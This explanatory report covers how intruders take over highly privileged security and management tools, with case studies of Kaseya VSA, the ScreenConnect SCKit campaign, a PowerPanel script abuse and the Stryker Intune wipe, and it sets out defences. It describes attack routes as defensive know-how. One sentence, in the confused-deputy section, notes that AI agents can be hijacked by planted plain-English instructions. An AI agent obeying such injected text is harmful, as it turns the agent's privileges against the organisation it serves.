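# Attacks on highly privileged security automation

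## What security automation is allowed to do, and how intruders take it over

Security automation is software that detects or responds to attacks using its own access rights on other systems. It can cut an infected laptop off from the network, end a stolen login session, delete a malicious file or block an address at the firewall, often before anyone on the security team has read the alert. Response authority is permission to take these kinds of action. Organisations usually grant it across all their machines, so an intruder who takes over the software can act on all of them too. In its *Security Control v3* guidance, Microsoft tells Azure cloud customers to restrict the administrators of security tools as well as those of the core login servers, because attackers who capture such tools "can immediately weaponize them".

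### The tools and their reach

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) puts an agent, a small program that runs all the time, on each computer. The agent watches for signs of attack and takes commands from a management console, which today is usually a website run by the vendor. From the console, an analyst can isolate the computer, quarantine a file or start live response, a remote command session on that machine. Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, has two levels of live response. Basic access lets analysts list running programs and download files. Advanced access also lets them place files on the machine, run scripts from a shared library and remove whatever they judge malicious. The practitioner guide *Abuse and Detection of M365D Live Response for privilege escalation* points out that the scripts run as Local System (administrators usually write SYSTEM), the account Windows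 itself runs under, which has almost unlimited rights on the machine. The analyst therefore needs no account on the computer. Pressing the cancel key stops a command only in the console, so a removal already under way on the computer may continue.

Device management is a central service, such as Microsoft Intune, that configures, updates and can erase enrolled laptops and phones. Administrators control it from a cloud portal. *Software Deployment Tools* (2017), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that Intune administrators can also run scripts as the SYSTEM account on office computers through Microsoft's related Configuration Manager. The erase function is meant for lost devices, but the same command can wipe devices across a whole company, as happened at the medical-equipment maker Stryker in March 2026.

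Remote monitoring and management (RMM) software lets IT staff or outside contractors operate many computers from one server. They can see the screen, install programs and run commands, generally through an agent that also runs as SYSTEM. A contractor's server may control computers at dozens of client companies. RMM and device management tools are mainly for administration, but security teams also rely on them to push out fixes, and they are just as useful to an intruder. MITRE lists cases of intruders using such tools going back years. Medusa, a ransomware group, pushed its encryption program to victims' machines through BigFix and PDQ Deploy, two ordinary deployment products.

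A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform mostly works through other tools. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partners including the US agencies CISA and NSA, defines SOAR as software that automates the response to unusual activity by applying "playbooks", scripted plans for particular events. A playbook might quarantine a system, block traffic or revoke a login. Staff write the playbooks in the platform's console, and an alert can then trigger one with nobody present. The platform uses a separate account for each connection, because the EDR console, the firewall and the identity system each require their own credential.

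Vendors are now building some of this ability to act across systems into single products. In August 2026, Microsoft's notice *MC1461704* (2026) announced one Defender workflow to disable a person's linked accounts, or end their sessions, across Active Directory, Okta, Google Workspace, Salesforce and other services. Microsoft planned to release it in mid-October.

### Why the rights are so broad

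Two 2023 attacks described by Microsoft illustrate the argument for giving security automation broad rights. On a Sunday evening in June, a ransomware group began attacking an industrial engineering firm's network and tried to encrypt its machines about half an hour later. In August, at around four on a Friday morning, intruders at a medical research lab reset the password of the default domain administrator, an account with control over the whole Windows network. Defender for Endpoint automatically blocked the compromised account in both attacks. An analyst at home for the weekend could easily have missed the half-hour window at the engineering firm, and a tool without the right to act against administrators could not have blocked the lab's account. Microsoft designed the block to work regardless of the account's privilege level. The Defender agent on each machine also enforces the block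 separately, because an intruder who already controls the central account server could reverse a block made there.

These examples come from a vendor describing its own product, but the timing problem is real whoever sells the tool. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise credits SOAR with matching the speed of automated attacks. It also warns that a badly configured platform may misclassify normal behaviour as an attack and isolate healthy systems. One defence would be to put the platform in a separate part of the network, but the Directorate cautions that this may limit what the platform can remedy.

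Requiring human approval is another obvious way to limit security automation, but Microsoft recommends the setting under which Defender removes threats without it. Even on the semi-automatic setting, the function that blocks attacks in progress needs no manual approval.

### Accounts that no person logs in to

A program cannot type in a code from a phone, so it logs in differently from a person. It can use a service account, which is an account for software rather than people, or an API token, which is a secret string that lets one program act on another system without a human login. Anyone who copies a token can use it unless the issuer has added restrictions. Service accounts and API tokens usually carry standing privilege, meaning that they hold their rights all the time, though an administrator could instead grant those rights for one task and then withdraw them.

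Microsoft's incident responders say it is not uncommon to find several service accounts with domain administrator rights on a single network. Staff rarely change the passwords, and multifactor authentication cannot protect the accounts. Microsoft generally recommends replacing standing privileges with just-in-time access, which grants rights only temporarily. This suits a human administrator with a planned job, but it is harder to apply to a response tool. Other software would have to grant the tool's rights when no staff are available, and an intruder could then attack that software.

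Defender for Identity is a Microsoft product that monitors account servers. According to Microsoft, its sensor acts by default as the server's own Local System account. A customer can instead set up a dedicated service account with narrower rights, but Microsoft warns against also using that account on other servers. An attacker who broke into one of those could retrieve the account's password, then change other people's passwords and disable their accounts. The default leaves no separate password to steal, but it gives the sensor the fullest rights available on the most sensitive kind of server in the company.

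### Why code on a domain controller amounts to control of the domain

That server is the domain controller, which holds the accounts of a Windows network (the domain) and controls who may log in to what. A domain administrator can change any of those accounts. If the controller has an EDR agent that runs scripts as SYSTEM, anyone who can send the agent a script can make themselves a domain administrator, because SYSTEM on a domain controller can alter the account directory. This is true even if the console lists that person only as a "responder" or a "patch operator".

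Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler (2023) generalize the argument in *What is Tier Zero*: if A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C. They use the name Tier Zero, from an older Microsoft scheme, for the assets that control a company's identities and everything the security of those assets depends on. They give the EDR agent on a domain controller as a "very common" example of such a dependency, and they quote a Microsoft list of privileged roles that includes the administrators of any security tool with agents on such systems. SpecterOps, a security company that maps these chains of control, applies the same rule to any system that can run code on a domain controller, but notes that attacks through such systems take more skill than attacks on the identity servers.

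Security automation gives power to more people than most companies assume. In *Limiting Domain Controller Attack Surface*, Blake (2025) counts the tool itself, its administrators and the administrators of the machine that hosts it. In a set-up that Blake calls all too common, the staff who manage ordinary workstations have this power too. Blake's firm, TrustedSec, reviews corporate networks and often meets reluctance to accept that the patching team has this much power.

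Expel, a company that monitors other firms' networks, publishes the permissions its software needs to disable a user's account. According to its *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* guide, Expel's application uploads a script to the live response library and runs it on the customer's domain controller. For this, the customer allows the application to use live response on the customer's machines, manage the script library and write to the cloud directory, and also enables unsigned scripts. These permissions are much wider than the task. Expel promises to use them only for actions the customer has chosen, and the automation does not work on administrators' accounts. But those limits are built into Expel's own software, and a thief who obtained the application's credential could use the permissions without going through that software.

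Blake would keep software on domain controllers, including such agents, to the bare minimum. Microsoft's *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (Fenigshtein, 2025) describes a company that ran two vendors' EDR products side by side. Attackers encrypted the domain controllers under the rival product but failed against those under Defender. A vendor's account of a competitor's failure is weak evidence about either product, but it does show what defenders fear if they leave a controller without automated response. As a middle course, Microsoft now offers a preview feature that lets customers choose at installation which remote actions the agent will accept on a sensitive server, and nobody can change that choice afterwards. If the customer rules out script execution, an intruder who controls the EDR console can no longer take over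 the domain by running scripts on a domain controller, but can still do plenty of damage elsewhere.

### Four routes to takeover

The simplest way for an intruder to take over a security tool is to steal an administrator's password, a live login session or an API token. The tool then runs the intruder's commands as if they came from its owner.

A flaw in the tool can let an intruder in without credentials. Internet-facing consoles and management servers are the most exposed.

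An intruder can also compromise a supplier, either the vendor that ships the software or a contractor that operates it. The intruder then gains the rights the customer has already granted to the software or the contractor.

An intruder can also plant input that leads the tool to misuse its own rights, without breaking in. Security specialists call a program tricked this way a confused deputy.

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, which translates code for the machine to run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name any file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler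 to open the file because it had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

The problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Nobody had stolen a password, and Hardy insists that the code was correct when it was written. Checking for forbidden file names would not have fixed it, because somebody would have to add every new sensitive file to the list. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the user could have passed on only the permissions they already had.

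Security automation is vulnerable to the same trick because it has to read material that attackers write. For example, a playbook might take web addresses from reported phishing emails and block them at the firewall. An attacker who puts the address of the company's payroll provider in such an email may get the company to block that provider. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) extends Hardy's warning to AI agents, which attackers can manipulate by planting instructions in plain English, a technique called prompt injection.

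### One stolen account in a company of 10,000 computers

The table below describes an invented company with 10,000 computers and a SOAR platform that uses a single automation account for four systems: EDR, identity, firewall and email. The rights in the EDR row are close to those of a real product, Ping Identity's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Connector*, which can isolate a device, release it, restrict which programs it runs and remove it from Defender's protection. For comparison, the last column shows what an intruder would get from one analyst's account that can view all four systems but change nothing.

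| System | With the automation account, a thief could | With the read-only account, a thief could |
|---|---|---|
| EDR | Isolate every computer, release those that defenders had isolated, remove machines from protection, and run scripts if the connection includes live response | See alerts, the list of devices and their known weaknesses |
| Identity | Disable accounts, starting with the security team's, end sessions, and re-enable accounts that defenders had shut off | See names, roles and recent logins |
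| Firewall | Cut off suppliers or whole offices, and lift existing blocks | See the rules and traffic logs |
| Email | Read or delete messages in any mailbox, including warnings to staff | See which messages the filter flagged |

Speed adds to the damage. If the EDR system accepts 100 orders a minute (an assumed figure), the thief can take all 10,000 computers off the network in an hour and forty minutes. Running scripts would take longer because Microsoft allows only 50 live response sessions at a time. A five-minute session on every computer would take about 17 hours. That limit offers little protection if the domain controllers accept scripts, because the thief can take over the domain with one session on one controller.

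The read-only account is still worth stealing, because a thief may be able to use the device list to find computers without Defender's agent. Intruders worked from such computers in both of the 2023 attacks that Microsoft described. But the thief needs a further break-in to do any harm, which gives the defenders more time to notice. The comparison also depends on what the company means by "read-only". The practitioner guide describes Microsoft's basic level of live response as covering read-only actions, but that level lets its holder download files of up to 3 GB from a machine, and on a domain controller some of those files contain the secrets of every account.

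## Remote-management servers: Kaseya in 2021 and ScreenConnect in 2026

Many small companies have no IT department and instead hire a managed service provider (MSP), a contractor that looks after many clients' computers from one RMM server. If a contractor has 30 clients with 50 computers each, an intruder who takes over the server can run commands on all 1,500 computers without breaking into each company separately. A client's firewall and passwords do little to prevent this, because the client has already allowed the contractor's RMM agent onto its computers. ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026), security notices from the maker of the RMM product ScreenConnect, describe MSPs as both targets in their own right and "a path into every client they serve".

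### Kaseya, July 2021

Ransomware criminals used that path on a large scale in July 2021. Kaseya sells an RMM product called VSA to MSPs and smaller businesses. Kaseya hosted the VSA server for some customers, while others ran it on their own premises. On Friday 2 July, at the start of the American Independence Day weekend, attackers began exploiting a flaw in the on-premises version. CISA's guidance for victims, *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, lists both MSPs and their customers among the targets.

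Huntress, a security company that monitors computers for small businesses and their contractors, concluded that the attackers had used a flaw in VSA's web interface to bypass the login and obtain a session that the server treated as logged in, The Cyber Post reported. They could then upload their own program and run commands on the server. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure had already told Kaseya about a flaw in VSA and, according to Cisco Talos (2021), was still working through the disclosure process when the attacks started. Kyle Hanslovan, Huntress's chief executive, saw no proof that the attackers knew how many businesses they would reach, and thought a "race against time" had shaped the attack.

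The attackers used the captured servers to send out a task called "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix". According to security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by ZDNET, the task was REvil ransomware disguised as an update to the management agent. The ransomware encrypted files at businesses that had never bought anything from Kaseya.

The computers accepted the task because an RMM agent is built to carry out tasks from its server. The agent can verify that a task came from the right server, as this one did, but not whether a technician or an intruder entered it there. Digital signatures would not have helped if the server did the signing. Contractors routinely use RMM agents to install updates, so a hot-fix on a Friday afternoon gave nobody an obvious reason to object. Nobody asked the clients to approve it, because they had handed such decisions to the contractor when they hired it.

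Kaseya said on the Monday night that the attackers had directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers, many of which provided IT services to other companies, and had reached fewer than 1,500 businesses downstream (reproduced in Rapid7, 2021). If both figures are close to the true totals, each compromised customer led to about 25 more companies on average. Cisco Talos gives the same figures as minimums, but Kaseya, their source, stated them as upper limits. Kaseya had an interest in reporting a low count. Cisco Talos also warned that attackers might have used VSA to get into organisations where no ransomware had run.

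Kaseya (2021) says that it learned of a potential attack at about 2 p.m. Eastern time and acted within an hour. It shut down the servers it hosted, although it found no evidence that the attackers had compromised any hosted customers. The attack was on customers' on-premises servers, and Kaseya could only advise the owners to switch those off. The company credited its response with saving thousands of businesses, but that claim is hard to check.

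Service began to return on 11 July. By then, contractors who followed the advice had spent nine days without the tool they normally used to repair clients' computers. While they waited for the patch, Kaseya told them to isolate the VSA server from their production networks and install monitoring software from the security company FireEye on it.

### Infecting the technician

In the Kaseya attack, malicious commands went from the server to the agents, the usual direction. In August 2026, Huntress found malware that sent malicious commands the other way, from an infected computer to the technician who connected to it.

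Huntress' *Rogue ScreenConnect Installations Across Unrelated Hosts Suggest Worm-Like Activity* (2026) describes three incidents at separate organisations, each of which began with an attacker tricking a user. One victim was looking for a refund form from Geek Squad, a computer repair service, and instead downloaded a rogue client, a copy of ScreenConnect that connects to the attacker's server rather than a contractor's. Huntress often sees such installations, but its analysts took notice this time because the ScreenConnect client repeatedly started the Windows program for running scripts, which they considered abnormal.

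The attackers had modified the client so that it waited for a technician to open a session. It then transferred four scripts with an instruction to run them, and the technician's ScreenConnect software ran them. The client kept a record of the connections it had targeted but deleted each entry when the session ended, so a technician who reconnected could be infected again. Depending on what the scripts found on a machine, they installed another backdoor or added a cryptocurrency miner. A technician's workstation is far more useful to an intruder than the first victim's computer, because the technician may have access to every customer's systems.

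ConnectWise released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2026-84869, on 8 September. Three days later, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ConnectWise security advisory (AV26-903)* (2026). The flaw was in the program on the technician's workstation, so a contractor who updated only the server was still vulnerable.

ThreatRoundup's *688,000 Requests and a 9-Second Takeover* (2026) reports Huntress's later finding that some technicians still had much older versions weeks after the fix. Between 20 October and 16 November, attackers posing as guests sent 42 MSPs' ScreenConnect servers about 688,000 requests to run a file, then waited for technicians to join. One technician joined on 12 November. About nine seconds after the attackers' script arrived, a rogue client on the technician's machine was in contact with the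 attackers' server.

### SCKit and the RMM+ extension

On 11 November 2026, an intruder got into several ScreenConnect panels hosted in ConnectWise's cloud. Managed service providers (MSPs) use these web consoles to send commands to their customers' computers. Huntress' *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays* calls the intruder's toolkit SCKit. According to Otto (2026), in *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say*, Huntress counted at least 288 computers with rogue ScreenConnect clients at 48 organisations. The intruder reached about a third of them in the first 10 minutes and all of them within about 90. Capstone Technologies Group's *ScreenConnect Attacks Breach MSPs and Impact Dozens of Organizations* reports at least six compromised MSPs, based on a slightly earlier count.

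SCKit stopped the contractor's ScreenConnect client on each computer and set up the intruder's copy in its place. The copy reused the real client's code libraries, so a quick look at the machine would show nothing odd.

At first it was unclear how the intruder had entered the panels. According to *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations* (Greig, 2026), a Huntress spokesperson said the data pointed to stolen credentials or hijacked sessions. But Huntress also found commands tied to RMM+ and traced the activity to it. RMM+ is an extension from an independent developer that lets other programs control ScreenConnect sessions. It bypasses ScreenConnect's user accounts, roles and multifactor authentication, and relies instead on one shared key. ConnectWise describes the key as a passphrase that customers set themselves, but in two versions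 of the extension it was blank by default, and the check accepted an empty value if nobody had set one. Anyone who could reach such an installation over the internet could send commands as if they were the contractor's own software.

The worm that Huntress reported and the authentication bypass that Arghire (2026) described in *Hackers Deploy Malware in Fresh ScreenConnect Campaign* therefore belong to one campaign. The intruder got into the panels through RMM+ and installed SCKit from them. ConnectWise was more cautious, and on 12 November it still described its view that extensions had been abused as an initial assessment. When it closed its investigation four days later, it did not explain any further how the intruder got in. It did report that researchers were seeing more attacks on on-premises servers where the extensions were still enabled, which fits Huntress's explanation.

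Nobody has established whether the August attackers were also behind SCKit. Both toolkits were designed to exploit the same flaw in technicians' software, but none of the server addresses that Huntress published in September appear in ConnectWise's November list. Attackers can easily change servers, so the lack of overlap is only weak evidence of separate groups.

Huntress calls SCKit a worm because its makers designed it to spread from one client to others. The rogue client waits for a technician to connect, then uses the September flaw to run code on the technician's workstation. That code copies the technician's session cookie, the data a browser sends to show a website that its user has already logged in. With a valid cookie, the toolkit can access the panel without a password or login code and send commands to the technician's other clients. Patil and Jasmin (2026), in *SCKit abuses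 ScreenConnect to deploy remote access and target technician sessions*, also identify technicians as targets.

The design seems to have failed in practice. Attempts to reuse a cookie had failed in every log Huntress had checked by 12 November, and ConnectWise said researchers had not seen the spread through technicians succeed. Greig describes infected computers passing malware on when technicians connected, but gives no specific case. The nine-second infection that same week shows that the first step can work against an outdated client, though no published evidence ties that attack to SCKit. The better-supported account is that the intruder entered each panel separately through RMM+ and pushed out the rogue clients with ordinary ScreenConnect commands.

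Huntress monitors clients' computers with its own software, so it could see what happened inside a customer's environment after a break-in, which ConnectWise cannot do. After Huntress and other firms reported the attacks, ConnectWise disabled RMM+ and four related extensions in about 400 cloud environments. That figure includes every environment that had one of the extensions, whether or not anyone had broken in. Huntress found that most of the installations it reviewed looked legitimate, and that customers had usually added the extension for a project and never removed it.

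Like Kaseya in 2021, ConnectWise could not act on servers that its customers ran themselves. By 13 November researchers were reporting attacks on those servers too, and ConnectWise could only urge their owners to disable the extensions. Kaseya's hosted customers had apparently escaped, but the first victims Huntress reported were ScreenConnect's hosted customers. Hosting lets a vendor shut off a vulnerable component for hundreds of customers at once, but it evidently does not keep intruders out.

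ConnectWise told its customers to investigate infected computers with EDR or another separate tool, not with ScreenConnect. It also told them to revoke active sessions, because a password reset alone may leave a stolen session working. Sam Decker and Nevan Beal, researchers at the security company Blackpoint Cyber, analyzed the toolkit and confirmed that the September patch blocks its exploit. They told Greig that an intruder with a hijacked session could still push malicious code through ScreenConnect's normal features, and they recommended extra safeguards around high-impact actions. One possible safeguard is to require a second administrator to approve such actions, but this requirement would also have to cover extensions like RMM+ that bypass user accounts.

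### A power-supply program on a domain controller

Software not usually considered a management tool can give an intruder the same rights. CyberPower's PowerPanel Business manages uninterruptible power supplies, the batteries that keep servers running during a power cut. It helps shut the servers down cleanly, and an administrator can set it to run a script when the power dips or fails. Symantec's *Behind the Power Outage* (2026) describes an intruder who used the script feature to take over a domain controller.

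The intruder uploaded scripts through the product's web console, and the PowerPanel service ran them as SYSTEM. The intruder used them to download more tools and try to collect the Active Directory database, which holds the domain's account secrets. The first attempts failed, so the intruder revised the scripts until they worked, then used the same method to start a program for long-term access. Symantec did not establish how the intruder got into the console. Public advisories list several weaknesses in the product, including a default administrator password, but a stolen password would have been enough.

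Customers install PowerPanel on the machines that most need a clean shutdown, such as database servers, file servers and domain controllers, though they may think of it as an accessory to their electrical equipment. Those are also the machines intruders most want. Under the chain-of-control rule that Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler set out, the PowerPanel installation on this domain controller belonged to Tier Zero, and so did everyone who could log in to its console. SpecterOps expects attacks through such dependencies to take more skill, but this one needed no complicated memory exploit once the intruder had access to the console. The attack was also easy to overlook, because the logs showed a power-management product running a command, as it does in an outage.

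### What a list of approved tools can stop

Companies often hear that they should approve a few remote-access tools and block the rest, as Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) recommends in a bulletin about attackers who used ScreenConnect. The advice addresses a real problem, because many intruders bring an RMM tool with them. Abuse of RMM tools accounted for 17.3% of the remote-access methods attackers used in 2024, according to Huntress' *Rogue RMMs*. In one of the August 2026 incidents, the infected computer had both a rogue ScreenConnect client and UltraViewer, another remote-control program, and a company that used neither product could have blocked both.

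The list is less useful to a company that has approved ScreenConnect. Kaspersky points out that remote-access tools like it carry valid digital signatures and that company policies often allow them. A rule that permits ScreenConnect by name may also permit an intruder's copy, which connects to a different server. Blackpoint Cyber's *ScreenConnect Abuse Surges in Rogue Access Campaigns* describes searching for rogue clients by the server address in the command that starts the program. A list that specifies the contractor's server as well as the product would catch more of these copies, including those that SCKit left behind.

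No such list would have stopped the Kaseya attack, because the client companies had accepted VSA and the ransomware reached their agents from the correct server. The SCKit commands also came from the contractors' own panels, so a list could at most have blocked the rogue clients that those commands installed. A company deciding which remote-access tools to approve would probably not have considered PowerPanel.

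A list of approved tools can still make it harder for an intruder to stay after taking over the victim's own server. On 1 August 2026, the software company N-able disclosed that attackers were exploiting an authentication bypass in N-central, its RMM platform. Sophos' *N-able N-central exploitation results in RMM tool deployment* reports that the attackers then installed other RMM tools and network tunnels to keep their access. Microsoft has also seen intruders add a second RMM tool after exploiting the first. Intruders need another way in because the owner will eventually patch the server or shut it down. If unapproved tools can't run on the computers, the intruder may lose access at that point.

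But until then, the intruder can run commands as SYSTEM and may be able to switch off whatever enforces the list on each computer. The intruders Microsoft describes disabled Windows safeguards before stealing credentials. A company can make this harder by also enforcing the list at a firewall the RMM server does not control, and blocking connections from its computers to any remote-access server except the contractor's.

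## Device management used to wipe a company: Stryker, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, intruders erased tens of thousands of computers and phones at Stryker, an American maker of surgical and orthopaedic equipment, reportedly with Microsoft Intune's wipe command. They apparently used a destructive function that the management tool already had, whereas the Kaseya attackers used a management server to deliver ransomware.

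### The night of 11 March

The most detailed account comes from an unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer, whose report Fixed Intel reposted. According to this source, the attackers took over an administrator account and used it to create an account with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in a company's Microsoft cloud. Between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, they used Intune's wipe command to erase nearly 80,000 devices. This was between 1:00 and 4:00 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan and shortly before the working day in Ireland, the company's largest hub outside the United States.

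Krebs on Security (2026) cited Irish news reports that Stryker had sent more than 5,000 workers home. An employee told the Irish Examiner that the attack had wiped any personal phone with Outlook on it. Login pages on company devices showed the logo of a group called Handala, and staff were using WhatsApp to find out when they could return to work. Callers to the media line at headquarters heard a recorded message about a "building emergency".

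On Telegram, Handala claimed responsibility for the attack and called it retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school on 28 February. The group presents itself as activist hackers, but the security company Palo Alto Networks links it to Iran's intelligence ministry.

Stryker informed investors the same day, 11 March. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes a "global disruption" to the company's Microsoft environment and gives no date for full recovery. It also says the company had no indication of ransomware or malware, a statement Stryker later had to correct.

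### How much of this Stryker has confirmed

The only device count from Stryker itself came seven weeks later, in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), where chief executive Kevin Lobo speaks of "having 40,000 laptops wiped" and also mentions other computers and people's phones. The source's figure of nearly 80,000 devices could be consistent with that if phones and other equipment made up the rest. Many news reports gave the number only as "thousands".

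Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Nobody outside the group has corroborated that number, and the group's other figures give little reason to trust it. For example, Handala said it had forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries, but Stryker's website listed employees in only 61.

Stryker's March filings do not mention Intune. The best official evidence of Intune's involvement is an alert that CISA (2026) issued on 18 March with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker. In it, CISA names Stryker, urges companies to secure Intune and warns of similar attacks that misuse "legitimate endpoint management software", but does not say that the attackers sent the wipe commands through Intune.

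*What the Stryker cyberattack teaches us* (Pomaranski and Human, 2026) still described the use of Intune as unconfirmed in a note added in June. Pomaranski and Human, who work for the security vendor ThreatLocker, think Stryker's later disclosures point to a different attack path. This seems unlikely, because the disclosures concern a malicious file that could not spread and, by ThreatLocker's own account, did not wipe devices. Such a file would not explain how employees lost the contents of their personal phones, but a command from a device management service would. Intune remains the best-supported explanation, even without public confirmation from Stryker.

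The claimed theft of 50 terabytes of data is more doubtful. BleepingComputer reported that investigators had found no sign of it, and *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) attributes the same finding to Stryker. Handala also has reason to exaggerate, since Palo Alto Networks says it publishes "proof" after its attacks to intimidate its targets. But the intruders had hidden their activity, so finding no traces in the first week did not rule out theft.

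### The correction about malware

Stryker repeated its early statement about malware several times, with varying caution. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) include a 12 March press statement that "there is no malware or ransomware detected" and a 15 March notice that there was no evidence of malware on its systems.

Stryker changed its account in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 23 March. The report said that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands, which let them hide what they were doing. The file could not spread inside or outside the company. Stryker also widened its description of the damage from the Microsoft environment to the corporate network, "including but not limited to" that environment.

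Stryker had hired Unit 42, the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, to investigate. Unit 42's *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026), a letter that Stryker attached to the filing, mentions unauthorised means of keeping access and "suspected malicious binaries", so there may have been more than the one file that Stryker described. The investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' or suppliers' systems, and no unauthorised activity after 11 March. The letter does not address whether the attackers copied Stryker's own data.

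The correction is consistent with the reports about Intune, because attackers can use a malicious file to stay hidden while they gain control of an administrator's account, then use a legitimate command to do the damage. Cybersecurity Dive wrote in April that the incident "resulted from" the file, but Stryker had not said that the attackers used the file to get in.

The mistake is understandable because investigators had little time before the first filing, the attackers had concealed their work, and wiped laptops keep little evidence of what ran on them before the wipe. A company in this position can truthfully say that it has not found malware yet, but customers deciding whether to reconnect their systems may take this to mean there was none.

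### Three weeks without production

The attack stopped Stryker's electronic ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Sales representatives took orders by hand where they could, and Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system. Lobo later told investors that Stryker "couldn't make product for almost 3 weeks".

Stryker's medical devices kept working. The company said its defibrillators, connected beds and surgical robots did not depend on the affected network. Some hospitals and software suppliers still paused data transmissions from the defibrillators, and some hospitals temporarily kept Stryker's sales representatives out.

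Shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations planned for the week of 16 March that needed patient-specific implants. Stryker also lost some urgent cases because its representatives could not get into hospitals. Many other orthopaedic operations went ahead because hospitals already had the implants in stock. In the first days, this stock protected patients more than anything Stryker could do to its computers.

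In an amended filing on 9 April, Stryker said that its factories were fully operational and that it had restored ordering and distribution (Whooley, 2026, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*). The company had concluded that the attack had a material effect on its first quarter, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, but it did not expect a material effect on its forecast for the year.

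Stryker has not published a total cost for the attack, and it declined to give MedTech Dive a figure for lost sales. First-quarter sales grew 2.6% to $6 billion, after growth of 10% to nearly 12% in every quarter of 2025. An RBC Capital Markets analyst calculated that sales, excluding acquisitions and currency effects, were about $317 million below analysts' expectations. Adjusted earnings per share fell 24 cents to $2.60.

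None of these numbers measures the cost of the attack. Tariffs and higher interest payments also reduced earnings, and Stryker expected to recover most of the missing sales later in the year. Some of those sales were for surgeries that had already taken place, but the company could not record them while its systems were down. The figures leave out the hospitals' costs and whatever employees lost from their own phones.

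### Why endpoint protection had little to detect

Malware that wipes data usually has to reach each computer, run there and overwrite files, and an EDR agent has a chance to recognise it at every step. That was true even in the Kaseya attack, where the ransomware arrived through a trusted channel but still had to encrypt files.

An Intune wipe gives the EDR agent much less to detect. Enrolling a company laptop sets it to accept commands from Microsoft's management service. The wipe command arrives through that service, and Windows resets itself using its own components. Pomaranski and Human point out that this requires no malicious program and looks like a legitimate administrative action to the device. Like the agents in the Kaseya attack, the laptop can check where a command came from but not who ordered it. The reset also removes the EDR agent.

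ThreatLocker offers a policy that blocks Intune's remote wipe on the device itself. This could work, but if someone steals a laptop, the customer would have to lift the block or find another way to wipe it. That may be a reasonable trade-off for laptops with encrypted disks, because a thief without the password can't read much on them.

The cloud logs are a better place to look for the attack because they survive a wipe of the devices. A new Global Administrator account created in the middle of the night is suspicious, and so are thousands of wipe commands from one account. But at 440 devices a minute, a security team that took half an hour to notice and disable the account would lose about 13,000 devices. Limiting how many devices one administrator can wipe per hour would save more of them than an alert, but CISA did not recommend such a limit.

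### Least-privilege roles and phishing-resistant login

CISA's alert recommended giving administrators only the rights they need, requiring phishing-resistant login, and having a second administrator approve sensitive actions. All three measures came from advice Microsoft had published a few days earlier. CISA said the same principles apply to other device management products.

Limiting administrators' rights means limiting both what they can do and which devices they can do it to. Microsoft (2026) suggests confining staff to the devices of one region or business unit. *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026), a guide from the security firm TrustedSec, reserves the wipe command for a small senior group. Help-desk staff can lock or restart a device, and policy managers can change its settings, but neither can wipe it. With both limits in place, an intruder who steals a help-desk account cannot wipe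 anything, and one who steals a senior account limited to Ireland can wipe only devices there.

None of these limits restrains a Global Administrator. An ordinary Intune administrator cannot appoint one, so if BleepingComputer's source is right, the attackers either stole an account with much wider rights than device management needs or used their first account to gain access to one. Few accounts should have such rights, and none should have them all the time. Perez recommends that administrators activate the Global Administrator role for at most an hour at a time, with another person's approval, and the Intune Administrator role for at most four hours. An attacker who stole a password while the role was inactive would then get an account without special rights, though one who controlled the administrator's computer could wait for the administrator to activate the role.

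A phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key, works only with the genuine website. An administrator who falls for a fake login page therefore gives the attacker nothing reusable, whereas an attacker who captures a six-digit code from a phone can immediately use it on the real website. The key does not protect the session after login, and SCKit's makers designed it to steal such sessions from ScreenConnect technicians. Microsoft therefore also advises companies to prepare for stolen sessions and to give administrators separate, locked-down workstations. Perez adds a fresh login every four hours, but the Stryker wipe reportedly took less time than that.

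Whether a security key would have stopped the attack on Stryker depends on how the attackers took over the administrator account, which Stryker did not explain in its March filings. A key would defeat a fake login page but might do little against a malicious file on a computer where an administrator had already logged in.

### How a second administrator approves a wipe

Microsoft extended multi-admin approval to the wipe command in May 2025, ten months before the attack. Stryker did not say in its March filings whether it used the feature.

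Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the procedure. An administrator who wants to erase a laptop submits a request with a reason, and Intune holds the command. A member of a designated approver group then approves or rejects the request. If it is approved, the first administrator must select "Complete" before Intune acts. A request expires if nobody acts on it for three days. Administrators cannot approve their own requests, even if they belong to the approver group, and the rule also applies to Global Administrators.

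Companies have to switch on approval separately for each kind of change. The device category covers wiping a device, retiring it (which removes company data and ends management) and deleting it from Intune. Other categories cover scripts, applications, configuration and compliance policies, administrators' roles, some tenant settings and the approval rules themselves.

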